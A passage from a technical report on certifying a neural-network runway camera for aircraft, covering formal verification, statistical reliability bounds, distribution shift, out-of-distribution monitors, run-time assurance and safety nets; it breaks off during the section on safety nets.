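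### From a proof to a safe landing

Developers may prove a property of the runway network over a region of images. The proof supports a safety claim only if the property expresses the safety requirement, the region contains the images the camera will capture, and the result holds for the arithmetic that the aircraft's computer uses.

Local robustness as usually defined fails the first condition, because a stable output can still be wrong. The developers can fix this by comparing the output with the labelled position y instead, and requiring ‖f(x′) − y‖∞ ≤ 3 pixels. Properties for object detectors also need careful definition. In one competition problem, a network passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the right object. That test would not be precise enough for landing an aircraft.

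A property can also be too strict. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks were built to favour repeating their previous advice. None of the ten properties covered whether aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that to future work combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion. Similarly, a proof about single images from the camera does not cover how the autopilot responds to a series of small errors.

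According to the 2021 white paper, the technique behind Reluplex covers only properties written as linear combinations of variables. The format used in the 2026 competition now allows non-linear operations and properties that involve several networks, though not every tool supports them.

### Why fog is not a small distance

The second condition is hardest to meet for the shifts that matter most to a runway camera. If the pavement has a brightness of 60 and the grass beside it 100, a region of radius 20 already contains an image in which both are 80 and the edge of the runway has vanished. At a distance of 2 km, with a visibility of 3 km and haze of brightness 200, the earlier haze formula changes the pavement from 60 to 181 and the grass from 100 to 187, both by far more than 20. The runway is still faintly visible in that haze, and the network is required to find it.

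A region that includes this hazy image needs a radius of at least 121, so it also contains blank grey images and images in which the runway is somewhere else. Only a network that ignored its input could give nearly the same answer for all of them, so the developers should not want the property to hold. Better tools will not help, because the problem is the choice of distance.

The remedy is to describe the change by its cause. For a photograph x and haze of brightness A, let

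x(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·A

where t is the share of the original contrast that remains. As t falls from 1 to 0.14, the image moves along a line from clear air to a visibility of 3 km. That line contains no blank images and no displaced runways. The proof has one varying quantity instead of 786,432, and developers can split its range into as many pieces as they need. Brightness and contrast work in the same way with two quantities. A successful proof would cover every level of haze between the levels that the testers tried, which is a real gain over the six rows of the haze test. It would still cover only that photograph and that model of haze.

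Camera movement is harder, because pixels do not change along a straight line when the viewpoint moves. One competition problem handles this for pictures of indoor rooms by using the lowest and highest values each pixel reaches during a small movement. The best tools decided 99 of its 100 questions and proved 93 of them. However, the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees either way. A proof for such a rotation spans 0.0005 degrees, so covering viewing angles from −2° to 2° would take 8,000 proofs for each scene and distance. Runways are further away than the walls of a room, so larger movements may be manageable, but someone would have to demonstrate this.

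Another approach puts a second network in front of the first. In the taxiing problem, an image generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing the surroundings, and produces the camera picture. A controller then steers from that picture. The properties require the controller's output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model, and nine tools decided all 60. Another problem uses a generator that slants handwritten digits, and six tools decided all 72 questions about it. These proofs cover whole ranges of realistic change with very few inputs. But they apply only to pictures the generator can produce, and comparison with real flights is needed to check whether these include real pictures.

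No such description exists for a new airport, because nobody can write the difference between two airports as a quantity from 0 to 1 where every value gives a plausible runway. Proofs around a thousand photographs from known airports do not cover a photograph from an unknown one, which will lie far outside all of those regions. Prophecy, a NASA tool that Brat describes, first infers a region in which the network probably behaves as required and then tries to prove that it does. This can produce larger regions than a fixed radius would. But Prophecy selects them because the network behaves well there, so the camera may seldom see any of the images they contain. Tests on held-out airports remain the better evidence of how the network will behave at a new one.

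### The arithmetic on the aircraft

Many proof methods treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but processors round them. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex but did not claim its results were guaranteed. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues run every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the same software, because the order of the calculations can change which side of a limit a close output falls on. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) treats soundness, including under floating-point arithmetic, as a desirable property for methods that verify safety-critical software. One competition tool, PyRAT, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

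Developers who cannot use such a tool can leave a margin in the proof. If the outputs of the network on the aircraft never differ from those of the trained network by more than 0.05 pixels, proving that the trained network's errors stay below 2.95 pixels is enough for a limit of three. The 0.05-pixel bound also needs a proof over the same region, because comparing the networks on test images would leave other inputs unchecked. Storing the weights in eight bits changes the function more, so it is simplest to prove the property again for the version that will fly.

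## Whether finite testing can establish robustness to rare inputs

Proofs cover regions around images that developers already have. For a new airport, or a kind of smoke that nobody listed, developers can only test the runway camera on a sample of approaches and infer how it will perform on the rest. A long-standing argument concludes that no affordable sample can support this inference when a failure would be catastrophic:

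1. The tolerable probability p of such a failure is tiny, about one in a billion per flight hour.
2. If n independent tests all succeed, they support only the claim that p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.
3. For so small a p, the necessary n is out of reach.
4. The tests come from one distribution of inputs and the flights from another, so the claim in step 2 may not apply to operation at all.

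Engineers made the first three points about ordinary software long before aircraft contained learned components. The fourth is more serious for a camera, because nobody can fully describe the images it will capture.

### The zero-failure bound

A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, places the chance in the inputs instead:

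p = Σₓ 1_f(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network f gives the wrong output for x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is therefore the total probability of the inputs that f gets wrong.

Suppose developers draw n independent inputs from P. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

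(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability after n tests with no failures is p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. The bound is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. If one test fails, it is about 4.7/n at 95% confidence.

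The same formula works for hours. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours, which a hundred aircraft can fly in a year at 3,000 hours each. For the runway camera, the natural unit is one approach. The last column uses the 20 airliners from the earlier flight trial, which record about 29,000 approaches a year.

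| Tolerable failures per approach | Failure-free approaches needed | Time with 20 airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

Even these figures assume independent tests. If failures depend on the airport, any number of failure-free approaches to 40 airports counts as only 40 tests. With 95% confidence, those tests show only that the network fails at fewer than about 7% of such airports.

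*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but the doubt eventually undermines it. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failures, but so would an unreliable one if each success made the next more likely. In some of the study's cases, a few isolated failures let confidence grow further than no failures at all, because they are evidence against the second explanation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that include this doubt, so an applicant doesn't have to assume independence but must state how much to doubt it.

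### Two papers from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues against relying on testing to establish the reliability of conventional software. It considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

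They then asked whether developers could find faults, correct them and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. A system that processes ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour target. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

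Testing and fixing software improves its reliability more and more slowly, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are rarer and fixing each one improves reliability less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

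Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network than for conventional software, because retraining can change every weight, whereas correcting one line of code leaves the other lines unchanged.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for T hours without failure will run for another t is

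T / (T + t)

After a system has run for T hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another T hours without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours of operation.

Prior knowledge helps, but the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on it. One prior belief the method allows is equivalent to having already seen b failure-free hours. After T failure-free hours of testing, the probability of surviving a further t hours then becomes (b + T) / (b + T + t). An assessor who wants an even chance of a million further failure-free hours, and can test for a thousand, needs a prior belief equivalent to the other 999,000.

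Both papers consider redundancy as a possible solution. If three separately written programs vote and their failures are independent, the combined failure rate can be very low, but independence needs evidence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal any joint failures.

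Later writers often took the 1993 work to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developers can pay for. They still think some requirements are well beyond it.

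### What distribution shift adds

So far, the tests and the flights have shared a distribution. Now let P be the distribution in testing and Q the one in operation, and suppose that no input is more than w times as likely in operation as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ w · P(x). If the right answers stay the same, then

R_Q(f) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Q(x) ≤ Σₓ 1_f(x) · w · P(x) = w · R_P(f)

If no input is more than w times as common in operation as in testing, the operational failure rate is at most w times the test failure rate. If developers have shown a rate below 10⁻⁵ in testing and w is 20, they can claim 2 × 10⁻⁴ in operation. To claim 10⁻⁵ in operation, they need 20 times as many tests. The actual rate is often lower than the bound, because it rises by the full factor only if all the failures occur on inputs that are w times as common in operation. If operation includes inputs that never occur in testing,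 no finite w exists, and the tests set no limit on how often the network fails on those inputs.

Suppose the network fails whenever melting snow forms a certain pattern across the start of the runway. The developers tested mostly in Spain, where one approach in a million shows that pattern. A northern airline meets it on one approach in a thousand. A million random tests miss it altogether with probability

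(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If no failure occurs in testing, the developers correctly conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than three approaches in a million fail under test conditions. At least one in a thousand of the airline's approaches then fails, more than 300 times that bound. The developers could not have detected this from their results. Had they known that w was 1,000, they could have claimed only that fewer than three approaches in a thousand would fail in service, which would have been true but of little use to the airline.

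Real shifts in the listed parameters of the ODD are often bounded. If weather records show that snow covers 1% of runways in the test data and 20% on the airline's routes, w is 20 for snow as a whole. But snowy images may also differ in ways that nobody has recorded. The melting pattern could be 1,000 times more common even though snow is only 20 times more common. To discover this from images, the developers would have to notice a pattern that appears once in a thousand operational approaches, without knowing what to look for. A few hundred recordings from the airline would probably contain no example.

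Reliability researchers have worked on this problem for conventional systems. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) calculates what developers can still claim when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in testing. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a bound according to how often each segment of the program runs under the new conditions, and in some cases gives a bound that holds for any change of conditions. The 2002 method is of little use for a neural network, because the network's software carries out essentially the same calculation for a snowy image as for a clear one. The frequencies of the code segments therefore stay the same, while the failure rate may change greatly.

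### Generalisation bounds from theory and from a test set

EASA's objective LM-04 asks for a guarantee about new data, but only for data from the same distribution. One way to obtain it uses the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for instance, can divide three suitably placed points in every way but can't do this for any four, so their VC dimension is three. If d is the VC dimension, N the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability that the claim is wrong, EASA gives the bound

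G < √( [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

for the generalisation gap G. Take a network that reports whether a runway is in view, with a VC dimension of one million and 100 million training images. Then d · ln(2N/d) is one million times ln 200, or about 5.3 million. Dividing by N gives 0.053, and the square root is about 0.23. The term with δ is too small to matter. If the network is wrong on 1% of its training images, the guarantee is only that it will be wrong on less than 24% of new ones.

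The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every distribution of inputs, including cases where a model has memorised its training images. A real network may do much better, but the developers can't confirm that with the formula. They would need about 124 billion images to bring the gap down to one percentage point.

A separate test set gives a far tighter result. The developers have fixed the network before they use these images, so the guarantee has to cover only one model and its size no longer matters. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the amount by which the expected error exceeds the measured test error, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

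√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of independent test images. The table compares the two for δ = 0.001.

| Number of images | VC bound, dimension one million | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 0.019 |
| 1 million | 0.83 | 0.0019 |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.00019 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 0.000019 |

The test-set bound could support a requirement of 98% accuracy, but it is poorly suited to rare failures because tightening it tenfold takes a hundred times as many images. When no test fails, the zero-failure bound is much tighter. At the same 99.9% confidence, a million tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 7 in a million, compared with 1,900 in a million from Hoeffding's inequality.

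### Making rare failures common in simulation

Step 3 of the argument is no longer true for simulated tests. Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception in 1993. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, its developers could check the ten-hour target in 1.3 years. They set it aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. But if a whole approach counts as one test and each processor can simulate one in a second, 1,000 processors can complete 3 billion approaches in 35 days.

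Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made it more practical to run large numbers of tests. They thought the doubt was now whether the test equipment represents reality and whether the program that judges each result does so correctly. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the network fail too often, no number of failure-free simulated approaches can raise the assessor's confidence that the network is reliable enough above 99%.

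Developers can also avoid running billions of ordinary approaches. In importance sampling, they deliberately draw dangerous conditions more often than nature does and then correct for it. If inputs come from a distribution S instead of the operational distribution Q, each failure counts with the weight Q(x)/S(x):

R_Q(f) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ 1_f(xᵢ) · Q(xᵢ)/S(xᵢ)

Suppose glare makes the network fail on one approach in a million. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, the developers need around 100 failures, or 100 million ordinary simulations. If they make the glare 10,000 times more common in the simulations, one run in a hundred fails, and each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. They then need only 10,000 runs to collect 100 failures, and the estimate is still one in a million.

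The saving in test runs depends on knowing where the failures are. A second cause of failure, such as the solar farm beside the runway, might affect ten approaches in a million in operation but only one run in a million under S, because the developers concentrated on glare. A test of 10,000 runs would then miss it 99% of the time, leaving the estimate at one in a million when the true figure is eleven in a million. The estimate would still look precise, because the glare failures give consistent results. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single solar-farm failure would be counted ten times and push the estimate to about one in a thousand, so the method is correct on average even though almost every individual estimate is misleading.

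Another technique, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. If one in ten landing approaches drifts slightly off the centreline, one in ten of those drifts further, and so on for six stages, the failure has a probability of one in a million. The simulator restarts from the approaches that reached each stage, so about 1,000 runs per stage may be enough to estimate this probability. Splitting suits failures that develop gradually, such as gusts pushing an aircraft off course, but not a network that moves from a correct answer to a wrong one without any measurable stage between them.

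Salako and Muhammad (2026) observe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically require a complete statement of prior beliefs, very detailed data or a validated simulation. To calculate the weights for the runway camera, the developers also need to know how often each rare condition occurs in reality. Weather records may supply this for wind or visibility, but nobody records how often melting snow forms a certain pattern.

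Testing known conditions separately is a simpler version of the same idea and needs less knowledge. If snow occurs on 1% of approaches and is allowed to cause at most one failure per million approaches overall, the network can fail on at most one snowy approach in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 snowy approaches, and random sampling would need about 3 million approaches to include that many. Rarer conditions need fewer tests, but ordinary approaches still need a full set.

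### Adding what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure bound doesn't take into account what was known before the tests. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but the result may depend heavily on details of the prior belief that nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable complete prior that agrees with them.

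For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, before any flight tests, that the camera meets an engineering goal ε that is stricter than the required limit p. Call this prior confidence θ. After n clean tests, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

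c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Solving this for n gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence. The engineering goal in the table is ten times stricter than the limit.

| Prior confidence that the camera meets the goal | Clean tests for a limit of 10⁻⁵ | Clean tests for a limit of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 173,000 | 1.7 billion |
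| 90% | 83,000 | 830 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Good prior evidence reduces the testing for the moderate limit by almost three quarters, which could decide whether a project is affordable. For the strict limit, the reduction is the same but the number is still hopeless. The zeros in the last row are not a gift from the mathematics. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests because other evidence has already done the work. (This confidence is a probability that the system meets the limit, whereas the 95% in the zero-failure bound describes how often a worse system would pass.)

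Justifying the 90% is difficult. A manufacturer could point to earlier networks that it developed in the same way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if k earlier products all succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will succeed is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier networks that resemble the new one and have each been shown in service to meet the goal. For a goal of 10⁻⁶, showing this takes millions of approaches per network, and no manufacturer of runway cameras has such a record.

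Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that has no learned component and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Test results from an earlier version of the network are a less promising source. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but carrying evidence over from earlier versions of machine-learning software is likely to be infeasible, because people cannot explain what has changed in the model.

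Cautious analysis doesn't make up for poor records either. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. When some records of its failures don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Airlines recording the runway camera's failures should therefore always note whether it returned a false position or no position.

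The same mathematics can be used more modestly to predict only the near future. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) proposes releasing an autonomous vehicle in stages, with each safe period supporting a prediction for the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a 91% chance of running for another tenth of T without failure. This may justify a small extension of a trial, but a 9% chance of catastrophic failure is far too high for carrying passengers. Staged release makes sense if someone can contain the early failures, for instance because the pilots do not yet use the camera's output.

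### Assuming that similar inputs give similar results

Engineers don't need to test a wing under every load. If the wing survives one and a half times the greatest expected load, they infer that it will survive smaller ones. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference does not hold for software, because software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

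A neural network seems a better candidate for finite testing because weighted sums and ReLUs form a continuous function, so a sufficiently small change in the image causes only a small change in the output. Suppose the error in the corner positions changes by at most half a pixel for each percentage point of contrast that haze removes. The developers take one photograph and test it at every second percentage point from 100% contrast down to 14%. If the error stays below 2.5 pixels in all 44 tests, it stays below three pixels at the infinitely many levels between them, since each is within one percentage point of a tested level.

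The half-pixel limit hasn't been proved. Continuity guarantees that some limit exists but not that it is small, and a faint pattern that moves a corner by 60 pixels shows how sharply a network's output can change. Measuring the change between neighbouring tests doesn't establish the limit, since a narrow spike could lie between them. The developers need a proof that covers the whole line of hazy images. Assumed smoothness is a reasonable guide to choosing tests, but an authority shouldn't count it as evidence until someone has proved it.

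### The dispute over certification by statistical testing

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless puts statistical testing at the centre of a certification scheme. The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the domain in which a system will work, minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. It also covers, among other things, how developers gather data and monitor the system afterwards. TÜV AUSTRIA, the company behind the scheme, audits AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in certification being possible.

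Supporters of this approach can accept almost all of the argument against testing, because nobody proposes to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by sampling and many components don't need a rate that low. Pai's example is a learned component that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The pilots also look out for the signs, so a missed alert is only a minor failure condition. The component's target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, which takes about 15,000 failure-free flights to support. Designers can also relax the target for a more critical component by adding independent protection.

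The best argument that supporters of testing have is that only a random sample from the domain measures how often the network is wrong there. A well-run development process shows that engineers were careful, and a proof covers only the property and region they specified. Sampling does not require anyone to understand the weights, and the sample includes properties that nobody listed, in the proportions in which they occur. Another laboratory can check the result by drawing a new sample. Regulators who reject this evidence have to rely on the opinion of experts, who cannot read the function the network computes.

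Opponents argue that nobody can draw a random sample from the domain in which the system will operate. A factory can define its domain as the parts that pass along one conveyor belt and pick some at random, but the runway camera's domain includes future winters, future airports and unplanned repairs. Test samples come from the past and from places that agreed to take part, so the calculation is exact for the sampled population but not for the conditions of future flights. The average also hides differences in risk, such as the higher risk to crews who regularly land at the one airport where the network fails. Once a certificate contains a number, people tend to forget the assumptions behind it. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect regard such figures as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion.

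The standards also disagree. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for safety validation at its most demanding level, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. DO-178B, the earlier aviation standard, set no numerical requirements for software errors because its writers did not trust the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position in 1993 as using "some other, insufficient method of certification" when nobody can show that software meets its target. They give a good reason not to drop the numbers altogether, which is that choosing between two certification methods means asking which lets fewer dangerous systems through, and that question is about probabilities.

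Finite testing can show that the runway camera meets targets down to about 10⁻⁵ per approach, as supporters argue, provided that the developers sample airports and seasons at random, report results for each condition separately and limit the approval to routes like those they sampled. DAL C, the highest level EASA currently allows for learned components, corresponds to failure conditions of about that frequency, although EASA chose it for other reasons. The opponents are right that testing isn't enough for a camera that lands an aircraft in fog on its own. No sample of real approaches could support its target, and a simulation long enough to do so would need validation that nobody can yet provide. An authority that approved such a camera anyway would be making what Littlewood and Strigini call a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, and they think it should present the approval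 that way.

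## Monitors, backup systems and checks in service

Testing can show that the runway camera's network fails on fewer than about one approach in 100,000, which is not nearly enough for landing in fog. Designers can ask less of the network if other parts of the system catch its errors. If the network fails with probability p per approach and a share m of those failures gets past the other parts, the system fails with probability

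q = p · m

If q must stay below 10⁻⁵ and a monitor misses 1% of the network's failures, the network can fail as often as once in 1,000 approaches. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate takes 3,000 approaches without a failure, compared with 300,000 without a monitor.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

Later images can also make up for an error in an earlier one. Pai works through this case for the component that detects no-entry signs during taxiing.

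A missing or false alert is a minor failure condition, so its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of the faults that could cause the failure condition, divides this limit among the parts of the system. Fault trees normally include probabilities only for hardware failures, but Pai adds the learned component's wrong answers as a further event, with a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this share because an aircraft encounters about two signs per flight, so the component may miss a sign on at most two taxi operations in 10,000.

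At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the camera must detect a sign from 85 metres away, just over a second remains, in which the network processes 12 images. The component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If r is the miss probability for each image and the misses are independent, then

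P(failure) = Σᵢ C(12, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when r is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the failure probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵. To measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, developers need about 26,400 independent images. A network that misses every tenth image can therefore satisfy a target of two failures in 10,000, provided that the misses are independent.

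EASA outlines a similar procedure in Issue 2 of its concept paper. The applicant lists the ways the component can fail, chooses error measures that can be converted into the probability of each failure, adds a margin for the generalisation gap, and works out how later processing changes the result. The applicant also looks for regions of the ODD where errors are unusually high, and limits the system's use there or adds protection.

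### When successive images fail together

Successive images of one sign are nearly identical, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, so a miss rate of 10% per image becomes a failure rate of 10% per sign, which is 500 times the target.

A milder dependence also invalidates the calculation. Suppose the network misses 9.5% of images on ordinary taxi operations and 60% in strong glare, which affects one operation in 100. The average miss rate is still 10%. But in glare the component fails to confirm the sign about two times in three, so it fails on about 0.67% of all operations, 33 times the target.

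Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that he uses the formula only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. This works if developers verify the requirement for the whole taxi operation. The network in the glare example would pass a test of the per-image rate alone.

The independence assumption is even more dangerous for the runway camera's false positions. A solar farm that looks like pavement will appear in all 12 images, and the network may place the runway on it every time. If each image instead had an independent 1% chance of giving a false position, and the system accepted a position when six of the 12 images agreed on it, the chance of at least six false positions would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which appears to meet the limit for a catastrophic failure.

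### Three kinds of monitor

A monitor can check the conditions, the image or the answer.

The first kind compares measured conditions with the ranges in the ODD. For the runway camera, it might reject an approach if visibility is below 3 km or the sun is less than 5° above the horizon. Engineers can build it from ordinary software and test every limit. But it needs trustworthy measurements, and an airport's visibility report may be half an hour old. It also cannot react to a condition that nobody listed, such as the solar farm.

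The second kind detects out-of-distribution inputs. It computes a score, often from values inside the network, for how much an image differs from the training images, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. EASA says that checking the limits of the domain is relatively simple for inputs with few dimensions but much harder for images, and suggests such a detector for images. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with Daedalean, includes out-of-distribution detection in the safety assessment of a system that detects other aircraft by camera. The score is only a rough guide to whether the network's answer is wrong, because the network may handle an odd-looking runway correctly and misread an ordinary one.

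The third kind compares the answer with another source. If the camera places the start of the runway 300 metres too near, its distance will differ by 300 metres from the one computed using a satellite position and a map. A monitor with a tolerance of 50 metres will detect this error however normal the image looks. It cannot confirm that the camera meets a sideways limit of 6 metres if the satellite position may be off by 10 metres. With only two sources, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so the safe response is usually to climb away. Comparing each answer with the previous one needs no second source, but it detects only sudden jumps and misses an error that stays the same throughout the approach.

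EASA expects applicants to combine detection with a response. When the component is outside its ODD, its other functions should continue to deliver the intended behaviour. When the system is outside its wider operational domain, EASA accepts that it cannot perform its function, but expects alerts and procedures that keep the aircraft safe.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more ordinary ones. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary approaches and on 3 for unfamiliar ones. The table gives the results for 100,000 approaches.

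| Threshold | Unfamiliar approaches caught | Unfamiliar approaches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 99 | 1 | 25,100 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 15,900 |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 2,270 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 135 |

To miss only 1%, the detector has to reject a quarter of all ordinary approaches. At a threshold of 2, there are 27 false alarms for every correct one, and crews would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If each alarm made the aircraft climb away, the monitor would also add risk and cost.

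An authority should ask for this detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold used in flight, rather than the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random ordinary one. That probability is a common measure of detectors, and this detector's 98% would be considered excellent in a research paper.

Distribution shift can also make the threshold unsuitable. If a new lens raises every score by 1, false alarms at a threshold of 2 rise from 2.3% to 15.9%, even if the network works as well as before. Raising the threshold to 3 restores the old rate, but developers then need new tests to find out what the detector now misses.

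The same tension appears even with only a few inputs. Christensen, Köster and colleagues derived an ODD from recordings. Used as a monitor for vertical collision avoidance, their method would have rejected 41% of valid test points and accepted some points from a region missing from its data. Camera images have hundreds of thousands of inputs, so a detector for them needs testing on realistic changes, such as new airports and seasons, before anyone assumes it will do better.

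### Handing control to a trusted backup

Run-time assurance adds a monitor and a simple backup to a complex function, such as a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard practice that ASTM International first wrote for drones, describes the arrangement. The complex function normally controls the aircraft. The monitor checks the aircraft's state against a safety boundary, and when the aircraft is about to cross it, a switch gives control to the backup, called the recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by conventional methods, so the safety argument depends on them instead of on the network.

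The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can guide an autonomous system to a fail-safe condition. The wrapper works with any algorithm that fits its interface, so testers can replace the network and keep the wrapper. They can also try riskier manoeuvres, because the wrapper protects the test aircraft. However, it requires extra computing, adds complexity and must itself be verified.

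The Department of Defense also calls it a significant challenge to define the boundary and check it in real time. The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. For an aircraft descending at speed v, the lowest height at which the backup must take over is roughly

h = h_min + v·t + v²/(2a) + e

Here h_min is the lowest safe height, t is the delay before the aircraft responds, a is its upward acceleration, and e is the possible error in the measured height. With a descent rate of 3.7 metres per second, a delay of 2 seconds, an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres, the switch has to act 17 metres above the lowest safe height. A wider margin is safer but interrupts more good approaches.

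The arrangement handles a network's steering errors better than its perception errors. If the camera reports a false runway, the autopilot may fly a perfect path towards it. A monitor that takes the aircraft's position from the camera will miss the error, so the boundary check needs its own trusted measurements. The recovery function also has to be safe wherever it might take over. Climbing away is a good response at 100 metres but may be impossible in the last moments before touchdown.

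### Safety nets for networks that replace a table

When engineers already know the correct answer for every input, they can build a stronger kind of backup called a safety net, which stores each input the network gets wrong along with the right answer. The system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the input is not there. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

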